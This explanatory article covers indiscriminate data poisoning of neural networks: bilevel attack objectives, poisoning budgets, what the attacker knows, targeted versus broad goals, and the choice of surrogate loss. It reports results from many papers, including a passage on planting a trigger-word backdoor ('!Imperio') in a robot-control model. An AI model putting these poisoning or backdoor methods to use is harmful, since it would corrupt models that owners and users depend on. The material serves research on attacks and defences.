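# The attacker's loss function in indiscriminate data poisoning of neural networks

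## How a poisoning attack is set up as an optimisation problem

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. Companies and researchers gather much of this data from the public web, users' feedback or outside suppliers, and anyone who can place material in those sources has some influence over the finished model. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the earliest attacks to between 2006 and 2010. In one, spam containing ordinary words taught a filter to reject legitimate mail.

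An indiscriminate poisoning attack, also called an availability attack, lowers a model's accuracy across ordinary inputs, whereas targeted poisoning causes errors on a few chosen inputs and leaves overall accuracy high. The victim is the party that trains on the corrupted data, or the model it trains. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) points out that an indiscriminate attack suits a victim who collects data from outside and runs the training itself. A dishonest contractor who trained the model for the victim would gain little from one, because the victim would check the model's accuracy on delivery and reject it.

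The attacker wants low accuracy but cannot optimise it directly. Accuracy depends only on how many answers are right, and a tiny change to the training data usually leaves that number unchanged, so the attacker can't tell which changes would lower it. The attacker therefore has to optimise a smoother quantity instead.

### Ordinary training

Practitioners divide their data into three parts. They use training data to set the model's weights (its adjustable numbers), validation data to make decisions during development, and test data, held back until the end, to measure how well the model handles new inputs. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Practitioners who need validation data take them from the training images.

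For each input a classifier computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Suppose a model gives an image the logits 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and ship. The probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The loss is therefore 0.41 if the image shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a ship. With only two classes, a single score $z$ is enough, and the probability of the positive class is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Logistic regression computes this score as a weighted sum of the input's features.

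Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and each step moves the weights the opposite way:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla \mathcal{L}(w_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which scales each step. To keep the example small, we treat the three logits as the weights. For the cat image, the gradient is the vector of probabilities with 1 subtracted from the cat entry, or about (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09). One step with $\eta = 1$ changes the logits to 2.33, 0.76 and −0.09, which raises the cat probability from 0.67 to 0.77 and cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.26. Real training repeats such steps thousands of times on batches of images, and can involve millions of weights or more.

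### The two-level problem

An attacker who adds points to the training data faces a problem with the victim's training inside it. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, write it as

$$\max_{D_p} \; \mathcal{L}(D_v, w_*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_* \in \arg\min_{w} \; \mathcal{L}(D_{tr} \cup D_p, \, w)$$

The right side of the formula is the inner problem, which describes ordinary training by a victim who does not know about the poison. The training set $D_{tr} \cup D_p$ combines the clean data $D_{tr}$ with the poisoned data $D_p$. $\mathcal{L}(D_{tr} \cup D_p, w)$ is the model's loss on this set when its weights are $w$. "Arg min" picks out weights that make this loss as small as possible, and $w_*$ stands for the weights the victim ends up with.

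On the left, the outer objective $\mathcal{L}(D_v, w_*)$ is the loss of the finished model on clean validation data $D_v$. The attacker chooses the poison $D_p$ to make this loss as large as possible. Because $D_v$ contains no poison, $D_p$ can affect the loss only by changing $w_*$. Researchers call the whole setup a bilevel problem. Lu and colleagues also describe it as a Stackelberg game, an economics term for a contest in which a leader moves first and a follower makes the best reply.

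Logistic regression is the simplest worked case. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) let the attacker add a fixed number of points to a two-class training set. Their labels are fixed, alternating between the classes, so the attacker chooses only their features, each between 0 and 1. The victim minimises cross-entropy on the combined data plus a penalty on large weights, $\lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2$, where $\beta$ is the weight vector. The attacker maximises cross-entropy on the clean training points alone, without the penalty.

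Adding five poisoned points for every hundred clean ones lowered average test accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on a breast-cancer dataset, 13.2 on a banknote dataset and 26.0 on a spam dataset. On stock-market data, accuracy fell by no more than 1.2 percentage points at any budget up to 20%, but the model trained on clean data was right only 51.2% of the time, so its accuracy had almost no room to fall.

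The penalty also guarantees that the inner problem has exactly one solution, so each choice of poison determines one set of weights. This isn't guaranteed for deep networks, because their training loss can have many low points, and the starting weights and the order of the data influence which one the victim reaches. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, therefore replace "the weights that minimise the loss" with "the weights that this training procedure produces". They fix every source of randomness while they compute the attack's gradient, and evaluate the outer objective at the weights where training stops.

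### The separate choices in the formula

The formula leaves four things open, and two attacks that both "maximise the loss" can differ in any of them.

Lu and colleagues use the same symbol $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss on both levels, but the attacker can measure damage with a different function from the one the victim minimises. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the two losses different names for this reason. In practice, attackers have mostly used the victim's loss. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) extended the problem from two classes to many and used cross-entropy on softmax probabilities as the outer loss in its experiments.

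Attacks differ in the data used to measure the outer loss. Costa and colleagues use the clean training points, while Muñoz-González and colleagues split the attacker's data into two non-overlapping sets, one for training and one for measuring damage. Engstrom and colleagues start from the loss the attacker cares about, the average over all inputs the model might receive, and estimate it on 10,000 validation images. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) uses one two-level formula for both indiscriminate and targeted poisoning. The attack is indiscriminate if the outer data represent the whole population and targeted if they are a chosen subset. Because the attacker has tuned the poison to the validation data, the damage has to be checked on other data, so *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) reports error on a separate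 test set.

An attacker allowed unlimited corruption could ruin any model, so every attack is given a budget that limits the corruption. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes limits on the number of poisoned points from limits on how much any one point can be changed. Biggio and Roli recommend testing at several strengths instead of one. The logistic-regression results support this, since the damage on the banknote data kept growing as the budget rose from 5% to 20%, while most of the damage on the spam data had already happened at 5%. Lu and colleagues held the budget at 3% and found that two older attacks on handwritten digits grew weaker as the training set grew, so results for a given percentage on a small sample are a poor guide to results on the full dataset.

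*The method of solution.* To improve the poison by gradient steps, the attacker needs to know how the outer objective responds to it. The chain rule splits that response into two factors:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(D_v, w_*)}{\partial D_p} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(D_v, w_*)}{\partial w_*} \cdot \frac{\partial w_*}{\partial D_p}$$

The left-hand factor, how the validation loss changes with the weights, is easy to compute. The other factor measures how the weights produced by an entire training run would shift if one pixel of one poisoned image changed. For simple models, an attacker can derive it from the equations that hold at the minimum. For deep networks, this takes too much computation or is unstable, so researchers approximate the factor or trace the computation back through the training steps.

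The quality of the solver can matter a great deal even when the objective stays the same. Lu and colleagues compared their attack with the earlier back-gradient attack of Muñoz-González and colleagues on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Both attacks address the two-level problem above, and both had a budget of 3%. The older attack lowered the accuracy of a small convolutional network by 0.09 percentage points after running for 2,153 hours, while the newer one lowered it by 1.11 points in 75 hours. The attacks also differ in how they make poisoned points. The older method flips their labels and builds them one at a time, while the newer one keeps the labels and has a neural network generate the points in batches. But the outer objective is the same for both, so it cannot explain the gap. Specialists in optimisation now use poisoning as a test problem for general-purpose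 solvers, as in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026), which adapts the code of Lu and colleagues.

### Three kinds of access

Lu and colleagues consider adding points the most realistic case, because an attacker can publish material on the web and wait for someone to collect it, without breaking into the victim's database. The poisoning fraction, $\varepsilon$, is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean training points. With 50,000 clean images, $\varepsilon = 3\%$ means adding 1,500 poisoned ones, so the victim trains on 51,500 images, of which 2.9% are poisoned. If the attacker adds as many points as there are clean ones, $\varepsilon$ is 100% but only half of the training set is poisoned. In general, the poisoned share of the training set is $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is always less than one.

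In a replacement attack, the attacker overwrites part of the training set, so its size stays the same. Engstrom and colleagues allow the attacker to change 1,000 of 40,000 training images, a poisoning fraction of 2.5%. The victim loses 1,000 clean images and gains 1,000 poisoned ones. Replacing points differs little from adding them when the budget is small. At a nominal budget of 100%, however, adding points produces a half-poisoned training set, while replacing them leaves no clean images.

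*Slightly changing every example.* The attacker may alter all the images, but each only a little. Image $x_i$ becomes $x_i + \delta_i$ and keeps its label, and no entry of $\delta_i$ may exceed the perturbation bound in magnitude. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and the bound is 8, a pixel of value 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The inner problem no longer includes any clean data and becomes $\arg\min_w \mathcal{L}(D_p, w)$. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) notes that the changes can be imperceptible in "unlearnable examples", which are training sets altered so that models trained on them fail on clean data. Cinà and colleagues call altering so much of the data "a very demanding setting" for an attacker, since few outsiders could change most of a training set collected from many sources. It is more plausible when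 the person making the changes owns the images and wants to stop others from training on them.

| Access to 50,000 clean images | Images the victim trains on | Untouched images | Poisoned share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Add 1,500 | 51,500 | 50,000 | 2.9% |
| Add 50,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50% |
| Replace 1,500 | 50,000 | 48,500 | 3% |
| Slightly change all | 50,000 | 0 | 100% |

The symbol $\varepsilon$ has different meanings in different papers. Lu and colleagues use it for the poisoning fraction, while Cinà and colleagues use it for the perturbation bound and write $p$ for the percentage of poisoned data. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.03 can therefore mean adding 3% more images or changing each pixel by up to 3% of the brightness range.

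### What the attacker knows

To solve the two-level problem exactly as written, the attacker must be able to run the victim's training, which requires the clean training data, the model's architecture and the training procedure. Lu and colleagues distinguish a perfect-knowledge attacker, who has all of these and the test data, from a training-only attacker, who lacks only the test data, and a training-data-only attacker, who does not know the model either. They study the training-only case because, they argue, test data are often private and attacks that use only the training data barely affect deep networks. For example, flipping labels at a 3% budget lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, by 0.16 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Engstrom and colleagues similarly give the attacker the training set and the learning algorithm but not the test set.

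Real attackers will usually know less. They can collect similar data, train a stand-in model, craft the poison against it and hope that it also damages the victim's model. Results from Engstrom and colleagues give an idea of how much this weakens an attack. They built their attack against a training procedure modified to make its gradients more useful, where it cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 92.4% to 78%. When they used the same poisoned images with a standard version of the procedure, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. The attack lost over a quarter of its effect even though the two procedures were similar, and a less informed attacker might lose far more.

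Researchers nevertheless assume a well-informed attacker, mainly because weak attacks can make a system look safe when it is not. Biggio and Roli describe a malware detector for PDF files that was tested in 2013 with attacks that altered the files it examined, not its training data. The most aggressive attack succeeded on 0.025% of malicious files, and the detector's designers credited its nonlinear classifier. Biggio and Roli's own group then designed an attack for nonlinear classifiers, and it worked. Assuming a fully informed attacker also gives defenders a worst case to plan for, since a defence that holds against such an attacker should also hold against one who knows less.

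But that reasoning applies to the best possible attack, and an experiment reports only the best attack its solver found. The measured damage is therefore a lower bound on the damage possible. Costa and colleagues used a solver that also computes an upper bound, so the true maximum lies between that bound and the damage from the strongest attack found so far. They gave the solver an hour per problem, but even for logistic regression it was difficult to certify that an attack was the best possible.

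## What counts as broad damage, and how targeted goals differ

Muñoz-González and colleagues describe an attacker's goal by three separate choices: the security violation, the attack specificity and the error specificity.

An attack's security violation is the kind of harm it does. An attack violates integrity if malicious activity gets through while the system otherwise works normally, as when a spam filter lets in one fraudster's messages. It violates availability if the system stops doing its normal job, as when the filter throws away everybody's legitimate mail. It violates privacy if the attacker obtains private information about the system, its users or its data.

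Attack specificity, which ranges from targeted to indiscriminate, describes which inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong. Error specificity describes which wrong answers the attacker wants. An error-generic attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, whereas an error-specific attack succeeds only if the model predicts the wrong class that the attacker chose. This second distinction applies only when there are three or more classes, because with two there is only one wrong answer.

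Some papers use these terms differently. In work on attacks that alter a model's inputs after training, "targeted" can mean that the attacker wants a particular wrong class, which Muñoz-González and colleagues would call error-specific. They also allow an availability attack to be targeted, for example if it denies service to a single user. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) uses "availability attack" only for attacks on overall accuracy. The term means the same as "indiscriminate attack" only in this narrower sense.

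### Any wrong answer or a chosen one

The error-generic objective is the outer objective of the two-level problem, in which the validation data keep their true labels:

$$\max_{D_p} \; \mathcal{L}(D_v, w_*)$$

For an error-specific attack, the attacker makes a copy of the validation data, $D_v'$, with the same inputs but with the labels the attacker would like the model to give. The objective is then

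$$\min_{D_p} \; \mathcal{L}(D_v', w_*)$$

The maximum becomes a minimum because a low loss on the attacker's labels means that the model is making the chosen mistakes.

Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify the cat image from earlier as "ship". Before the attack, the loss is 0.41 on the true label, "cat", and 2.41 on "ship". Poisoning changes the probabilities to 0.05 for cat, 0.90 for dog and 0.05 for ship. The loss on "cat" rises to 3.00, so the error-generic attack has succeeded. But the loss on "ship" also rises to 3.00, so the attacker is worse off by the error-specific objective, even though the model now confidently classifies the cat as a dog.

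An error-specific attack can still be indiscriminate. The attacker could relabel every cat in the validation data as a dog, every dog as a ship and every ship as a cat. A model that learned these labels would have zero accuracy. If the attacker instead relabelled everything as "ship", the model would still classify ships correctly, and its accuracy on three equally common classes would fall only to one third. The damage would still be across the whole distribution, although every error would go to the same class.

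The same formula can describe a targeted attack. Muñoz-González and colleagues note that some of the attacker's labels may match the true ones. An attacker who changes the label of one validation image and keeps the rest wants a model that misclassifies that image and otherwise behaves normally.

### The targeted objective

Most targeted attacks on deep networks use a shorter formula that leaves out the other images. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, give the example of a security system that classifies luggage, and an attacker who wants it to pass one particular suitcase as safe. For $T$ target images $x_i^t$, each with a wrong label $y_i^{\text{adv}}$, the attacker solves

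$$\min_{D_p} \; \sum_{i=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}\big((x_i^t, y_i^{\text{adv}}), \, w_*\big)$$

$T$ is usually 1. This objective does not reward the attacker for keeping the model accurate elsewhere. Accuracy stays high because the attacker alters few images, each only slightly, and the model still learns the right answers from the rest of the training set. On CIFAR-10, Geiping and colleagues altered 1% of the training images in place, changing no pixel by more than 16 on the 0–255 scale. ResNet-18 then assigned the target image to the chosen wrong class in 90% of trials, while accuracy on the other validation images fell by about 0.1 percentage points.

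*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) uses a different loss for the same goal, which drops below zero once the model prefers the attacker's class to every other. It also tests a targeted attack, called "self-concealment", in which the attacker doesn't choose the wrong class. For example, someone might submit altered photographs of themselves so that a face-recognition system later fails to identify them. The loss is $-\log(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the target's true class, so it doesn't matter which wrong class the model predicts. With a budget of 10% of the training data, the attack succeeded in all trials on images of birds and in 95% of trials on images of aeroplanes.

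The choice of inputs and the choice of errors are therefore independent:

| Inputs the attacker cares about | Any wrong class will do | Only a chosen wrong class will do |
|---|---|---|
| One or a few | Stop a system from recognising one person | Have one suitcase classified as safe |
| Ordinary inputs in general | Raise the loss on clean validation data | Teach the model to swap the classes around |

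Broad damage and targeted misclassification require very different changes to the model. A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one or more for each class, and the decision boundary is where the predicted class changes. To flip one image, the attacker only has to bend the boundary until that image lies on the wrong side, and deep networks are flexible enough to allow this. Geiping and colleagues point out that an unrestricted attacker could add the target image to the training set with the wrong label, and the network would learn it like any other example. Their attack imitates the effect of that mislabelled image with images that look normal and have correct labels.

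An indiscriminate attacker has to move the decision boundary past a large share of all inputs, including inputs neither the attacker nor the victim has seen. If the attacker can only add points, the clean training data stay in place and pull the boundary back almost everywhere. A victim can notice broad damage by measuring accuracy on trusted data. Huang and colleagues argue that targeted attacks are much harder to counter because the victim doesn't know which input to check.

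### Borderline cases

*One subpopulation.* An attacker may want the model to fail on one kind of input, such as one demographic group or one type of street sign. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes indiscriminate and targeted poisoning as two extremes and places this goal between them. Jagielski and colleagues measure it with two quantities. Let $S$ be the subpopulation, $f_c$ the model trained on clean data and $f_p$ the model trained on poisoned data. Then

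$$\text{target damage} = \Pr[f_p(x) \neq y \mid x \in S] - \Pr[f_c(x) \neq y \mid x \in S]$$

Collateral damage is the same difference for inputs outside $S$. The attacker wants high target damage and low collateral damage. The attack is targeted if $S$ contains a single image. It is indiscriminate if $S$ contains every possible input, which leaves no collateral damage to limit.

A subpopulation attack differs from a targeted attack on a long list of images because the damage has to extend to members of the group that the attacker has never seen. Jagielski and colleagues therefore measure damage on test images that were not used to build the attack. *Fragile Giants* (2024) makes the same distinction, with the subpopulation attacker aiming at a distribution and the targeted attacker at known points.

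In one experiment, researchers sorted CIFAR-10 images into 100 groups by similarity and attacked the groups separately, adding mislabelled images from the group to a training set of 25,000. The victim was a 16-layer network pretrained on another image collection. When they added as many poisoned images as the group had members, the five worst-hit groups lost 61.6 percentage points of accuracy on average, while accuracy outside the targeted group fell by 1.3 points. These five groups had about 180 training images each, or 0.7% of the set. If each makes up the same share of the test data, overall accuracy fell by only about 1.7 points, mostly from the accuracy lost outside the targeted group.

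Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how widely an attack's damage is spread. A drop of one percentage point could mean that the model has become slightly less reliable on every kind of input, or that it now fails completely on one kind in a hundred.

The same problem arises on a larger scale if the attacker targets all birds in CIFAR-10, which make up a tenth of the test images. If a model had 95% accuracy on every class and now misses every bird, its overall accuracy falls to 85.5%. That drop is larger than many indiscriminate attacks achieve, yet the other nine classes are unaffected. Experimenters have to report accuracy for each class to distinguish this kind of attack from an indiscriminate one.

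Huang and colleagues tested an attack that they describe as "indiscriminate for a specific class (bird)" and label error-specific. The description could mean that the attack makes the model fail on birds or that it makes the model call other things birds. In the terms of Muñoz-González and colleagues, the first is a choice of inputs and the second is a choice of errors.

*Failure on a trigger word.* A denial-of-service attack, which makes a system unusable, can be targeted rather than indiscriminate. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, built one that leaves ordinary use unaffected. Their victim model, smolVLA, controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They trained it on 320 recorded demonstrations to pick up a toy brick and put it on a black square. They then added at most three poisoned recordings, in which the made-up word "!Imperio" preceded the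 instruction and the arm went to one fixed position instead of doing the task.

With three poisoned recordings in the training data, the robot never completed the task when the instruction contained the trigger word. With one, it succeeded in 6.7% of trials. On instructions without the word, it succeeded about half the time, whether or not the training data contained poison. That last comparison used only 30 trials per model, so it could have missed a drop of several percentage points. However, the arm's predicted movements on 80 held-out recordings were also about as accurate with poisoning as without it.

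The trigger word alone lowered the unpoisoned model's success rate from about 50% to 27.8%, probably because the model had never been trained on such an instruction. The poison can therefore account only for the remaining fall from 27.8% to zero.

This attack is a backdoor, in which the attacker plants a hidden response in the model and later triggers it by changing the input. Despite its name, it is not indiscriminate, because accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall. Jagielski and colleagues describe a backdoor's target distribution as ordinary data with the trigger added, and the ordinary data as the distribution on which performance must not change. "Denial of service" describes what happens to the robot once the word appears, but classifying the attack also requires knowing on which inputs the attacker wants this to happen.

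### Whether targeted attacks add up

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, argue that although targeted attacks on deep networks work well, running many of them at once is not a feasible way to cause broad damage. They note that some targeted attacks alter up to 10% of the training data to change how a single image is classified, and that such attacks often fail when given more than a handful of targets. In their view, the attacks depend on the network's ability to "gerrymander" its decision boundary around a few chosen images, which cannot work for the distribution as a whole.

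The 10% figure is at the high end, since Geiping and colleagues usually needed to alter only 1% of the training data. Even at 1% each, 100 separate attacks would use up the entire training set. If none of them interfered with another, they would flip about 90 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images and lower accuracy by 0.9 points. But some attacks need far less data. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, Geiping and colleagues flipped a chosen image in 80% of trials by altering 0.05% of the training data. At that rate an attacker could target 2,000 images before using up the training set, so the amount of data one attack needs isn't enough to determine whether many targeted attacks could add up to broad damage.

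Interference between attacks is better evidence for Fowl and colleagues' conclusion. Geiping and colleagues tried to change how a network classified several randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, using one set of poisoned data. The last column is the success rate multiplied by the number of targets.

| Targets | Training images altered | Success per target | Images flipped, on average |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
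| 1 | 1% | 90% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1% | 36% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4% | 65% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 4% | 26% | 2.1 |
| 16 | 4% | 18% | 2.9 |

With four times the budget and sixteen times as many targets, the attack flipped about three images instead of one. Geiping and colleagues explain that each additional target leaves less of the budget for the others, and that random images have too little in common to share it.

An attacker can flip more targets with the same poisoning budget when the targets are similar. Jagielski and colleagues ran the same attack on sets of 30 images at a 1% budget. It flipped 7.2% of the targets (about two images) when they came at random from one class, and 13.4% (about four) when they came from one cluster of similar images. The most successful attack on a cluster flipped 95% of its targets. Targeted attacks can thus reinforce one another to some extent, but the gain comes from concentrating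 on one region of the data, whereas an indiscriminate attacker needs damage spread across the data.

A targeted attacker already has the target images, and Jagielski and colleagues note that such attacks harm only the points the attacker built them for. An attacker who wants errors on unseen inputs, such as next month's photographs, cannot list them in advance.

The alternative is to solve for the poison as a targeted attack does, but with an indiscriminate objective. Huang and colleagues did this by replacing the loss on one target with the average loss on random batches of held-out images. The model's error rate rose by a few percentage points, whereas the versions with only a few targets reached success rates above 10%. Huang and colleagues suggest that a loss covering all held-out images requires the poison to do too much at once.

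Because the solver stayed the same, this is a fairly clean test of the objective, but the two kinds of result are on different scales. The success rate measures how often the attack flips its chosen images, while the rise in error measures extra mistakes over the whole test set. A rise of three percentage points on 10,000 images means 300 extra mistakes, many more than any of the attacks in the table produced. The indiscriminate version therefore does far more damage to accuracy, even though its result looks weak beside a high success rate on one image.

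Lu and colleagues later ran an adapted version of MetaPoison on CIFAR-10, adding poisoned points equal to 3% of the clean training data. They compared it with label flipping and with TGDA, their own attack designed for indiscriminate damage.

| Attack | Accuracy drop, small convolutional network | Accuracy drop, ResNet-18 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flipped labels | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Adapted MetaPoison | 1.13 | 2.05 |
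| TGDA | 4.29 | 5.54 |

The MetaPoison figure for the small network may contain a misprint, since Lu and colleagues report accuracies of 69.44% before the attack and 68.14% after it, a difference of 1.30 points. Either way, the adapted attack did more damage than flipped labels and much less than TGDA.

Lu and colleagues attribute MetaPoison's weakness as an indiscriminate attack to its origin as a targeted one. Their comparison with TGDA can't establish this, because the two attacks differ in their solvers as well as in the goals they were designed for. MetaPoison looks ahead only two training steps at a time, averages over 24 partly trained models and adjusts the poisoned images directly. TGDA estimates how the fully trained weights would respond to a change in the poison, and uses a neural network to generate the images. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap. The results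 show only that this version of MetaPoison, with settings carried over from the targeted attack, had little effect, so its method might still work for an indiscriminate goal.

Average success rates for targeted attacks also hide large differences between images. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran the *Witches' Brew* attack on 100 CIFAR-10 test images of aeroplanes, trying to make the network misclassify each image as each of the nine other classes. They replaced 1% of the training data and repeated every attack eight times. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked every time and 17.44% worked in fewer than 40% of trials.

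To predict which test images would resist the attack, Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean models and recorded how often the models classified each image correctly during training. Among aeroplanes, the attack succeeded in 93.83% of trials on the 50 images classified correctly least often and in 47.28% on the 50 classified correctly most often. The pattern held for all ten classes of CIFAR-10, but not for a harder dataset with 200 classes.

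The images that are easiest to flip are worth the least to an indiscriminate attacker. A targeted attack flipped one image of a car in 98.61% of trials, but models had classified that image correctly less than 3% of the time during clean training. A clean model would probably misclassify it anyway, so flipping it to another wrong class barely reduces the victim's accuracy. That accuracy comes mainly from images that clean models consistently classify correctly, and these are harder to flip. On ten such images, raising the poisoning budget from 1% to 5% of the training data increased the success rate only from 64% to 73%, even though each attack had to flip only one image.

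## Loss functions that stand in for accuracy

The 0-1 loss is 1 if a model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Its average over a dataset is the error rate. The cat image has logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and ship. If the cat logit falls but stays above 1, the model still answers "cat" and the loss stays at 0. The loss jumps to 1 when the cat logit drops below 1, and stays there if the logit falls further. The slope is zero on both sides of the jump and undefined at the jump itself, so it gives gradient methods no direction to move in. Averaging over thousands of images makes the jumps smaller, but the loss is still flat between them.

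Attackers therefore use a smoother loss. *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks* (2017), an early paper on the subject, treats minimising accuracy as mathematically "the same as maximizing the loss" on normal data, whether that loss is squared error or cross-entropy. Raising the loss usually lowers accuracy, but a smooth loss also depends on how confident the model is, so an attacker can sometimes raise it without causing more mistakes.

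### The candidate losses

Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct class of a validation point.

The hinge loss comes from support vector machines, an older type of two-class classifier. For a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and a score $s$, it is $\max(0, 1 - ys)$. The loss is zero if the score is on the correct side by at least 1, and otherwise rises linearly as the score moves in the wrong direction. Muñoz-González and colleagues give it as the outer loss for attacks on support vector machines. When an attacker maximises it, the gradient with respect to the score has the same size for every point that is wrong or right by less than 1, and is zero for points that are right by more than 1.

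Most attacks on neural networks maximise cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. This loss has no upper limit, because $p$ can get as close to zero as the model's scores allow.

The attacker minimises reverse cross-entropy, $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the correct class. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) used it in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* to train networks to misclassify chosen examples, and Fowl and colleagues later adopted it for an attack that alters a whole training set. The loss grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1 and falls to zero as $p$ approaches 0, so the attacker starts where it is large and reduces it towards zero. With two classes, it equals ordinary cross-entropy with the labels swapped.

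For error-specific goals, the attacker can minimise cross-entropy towards a chosen wrong label, $-\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability the model assigns to that label. This loss also has a lower bound of zero, but a point reaches it only when $p_t = 1$.

Margin losses compare logits directly:

$$m = z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and the maximum is over the logits of all other classes. The margin is positive if the model is right and negative if it is wrong, so its sign determines the 0-1 loss. An attacker who minimises $m$ can keep lowering it on a single point without limit. Replacing $m$ with $\max(m, -\kappa)$ prevents this, because a point stops contributing to the gradient once it is wrong by $\kappa$. Huang and colleagues used a loss of this kind in MetaPoison for a chosen wrong class.

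An attacker can also cap the cross-entropy. Two 2018 papers did this for universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns of pixel changes added to every image a trained model sees. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) replaced the loss on each image by $\min(-\log p, \beta)$ and used $\beta = 9$ in one experiment. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) set the cap at $-\log 0.2$, or about 1.61, so the attacker gains nothing by pushing $p$ below 0.2. That cap can stop the attack too early when there are many classes. With ten, a correct class at 0.2 can still be the most probable if the other nine share the remaining 0.8 evenly.

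The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer, and it never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) introduced it for attacks on segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel of an image.

| Loss | Attacker's direction | Bounded in that direction? | Points that dominate the gradient | Gradient vanishes for |
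|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | Up | No | All points that are wrong or narrowly right, equally | Points right by more than 1 |
| Cross-entropy | Up | No | Confidently wrong points | Confidently right points |
| Reverse cross-entropy | Down | Yes, at 0 | Confidently right points | Confidently wrong points |
| Cross-entropy to a chosen wrong label | Down | Yes, at 0 | Points where the chosen label is improbable | Points confidently given the chosen label |
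| Margin with a floor | Down | Yes, at the floor | All points above the floor, equally | Points below the floor |
| Capped cross-entropy | Up | Yes, at the cap | Points just short of the cap | Points past the cap, or confidently right |
| Jensen-Shannon | Up | Yes, at 0.69 | Points with $p$ near 0.3 | Confidently right and confidently wrong points |

### The push on the correct class

The derivative of a loss with respect to $z_y$ measures how strongly an attacker using that loss pushes down the correct answer. Under softmax, $\partial p / \partial z_y = p(1-p)$, so the chain rule gives

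$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z_y} = -\frac{1}{p}\,p(1-p) = -(1-p)$$

$$\frac{\partial(-\log(1-p))}{\partial z_y} = \frac{1}{1-p}\,p(1-p) = p$$

The attacker can raise cross-entropy or lower reverse cross-entropy, and either one pushes down $z_y$, the logit of the correct class. If the model gives that class probability $p$, the gradient with respect to $z_y$ has magnitude $1-p$ for cross-entropy and $p$ for reverse cross-entropy. On a point that the model gets right with $p = 0.99$, these magnitudes are 0.01 and 0.99, and they swap when $p = 0.01$.

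Maximising cross-entropy pushes the logit of each wrong class $k$ up with force $p_k$, and minimising reverse cross-entropy pushes it up with force $p\,p_k/(1-p)$. For every logit, including the true class's, the second force is the first multiplied by $p/(1-p)$. For a single example on a single model, the two losses therefore push the logits in the same direction and differ only in strength. The choice between them matters when the attacker sums the loss over many examples, because it determines how much weight each example gets.

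Suppose a model classifies 95 of 100 validation points correctly, each with $p = 0.99$, and assigns the correct class a probability of 0.1 on the other five. With cross-entropy, the gradients with respect to the correct class's logit have a total size of 0.95 for the 95 correct points and 4.5 for the five wrong ones, so over four fifths of the total comes from points the model already gets wrong. With reverse cross-entropy, the totals are about 94 and 0.5. Maximising cross-entropy may still worsen the model's predictions on the 95 correct points, because all its predictions depend on the same weights.

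Croce and colleagues derive a similar result for the gradient over all $K$ logits. For cross-entropy, its squared length satisfies

$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p)^2 \;\le\; \lVert \nabla \mathcal{L} \rVert^2 \;\le\; (1-p)^2 + (1-p)$$

Both bounds rise as $p$ falls, so the points that are most wrong have the most influence.

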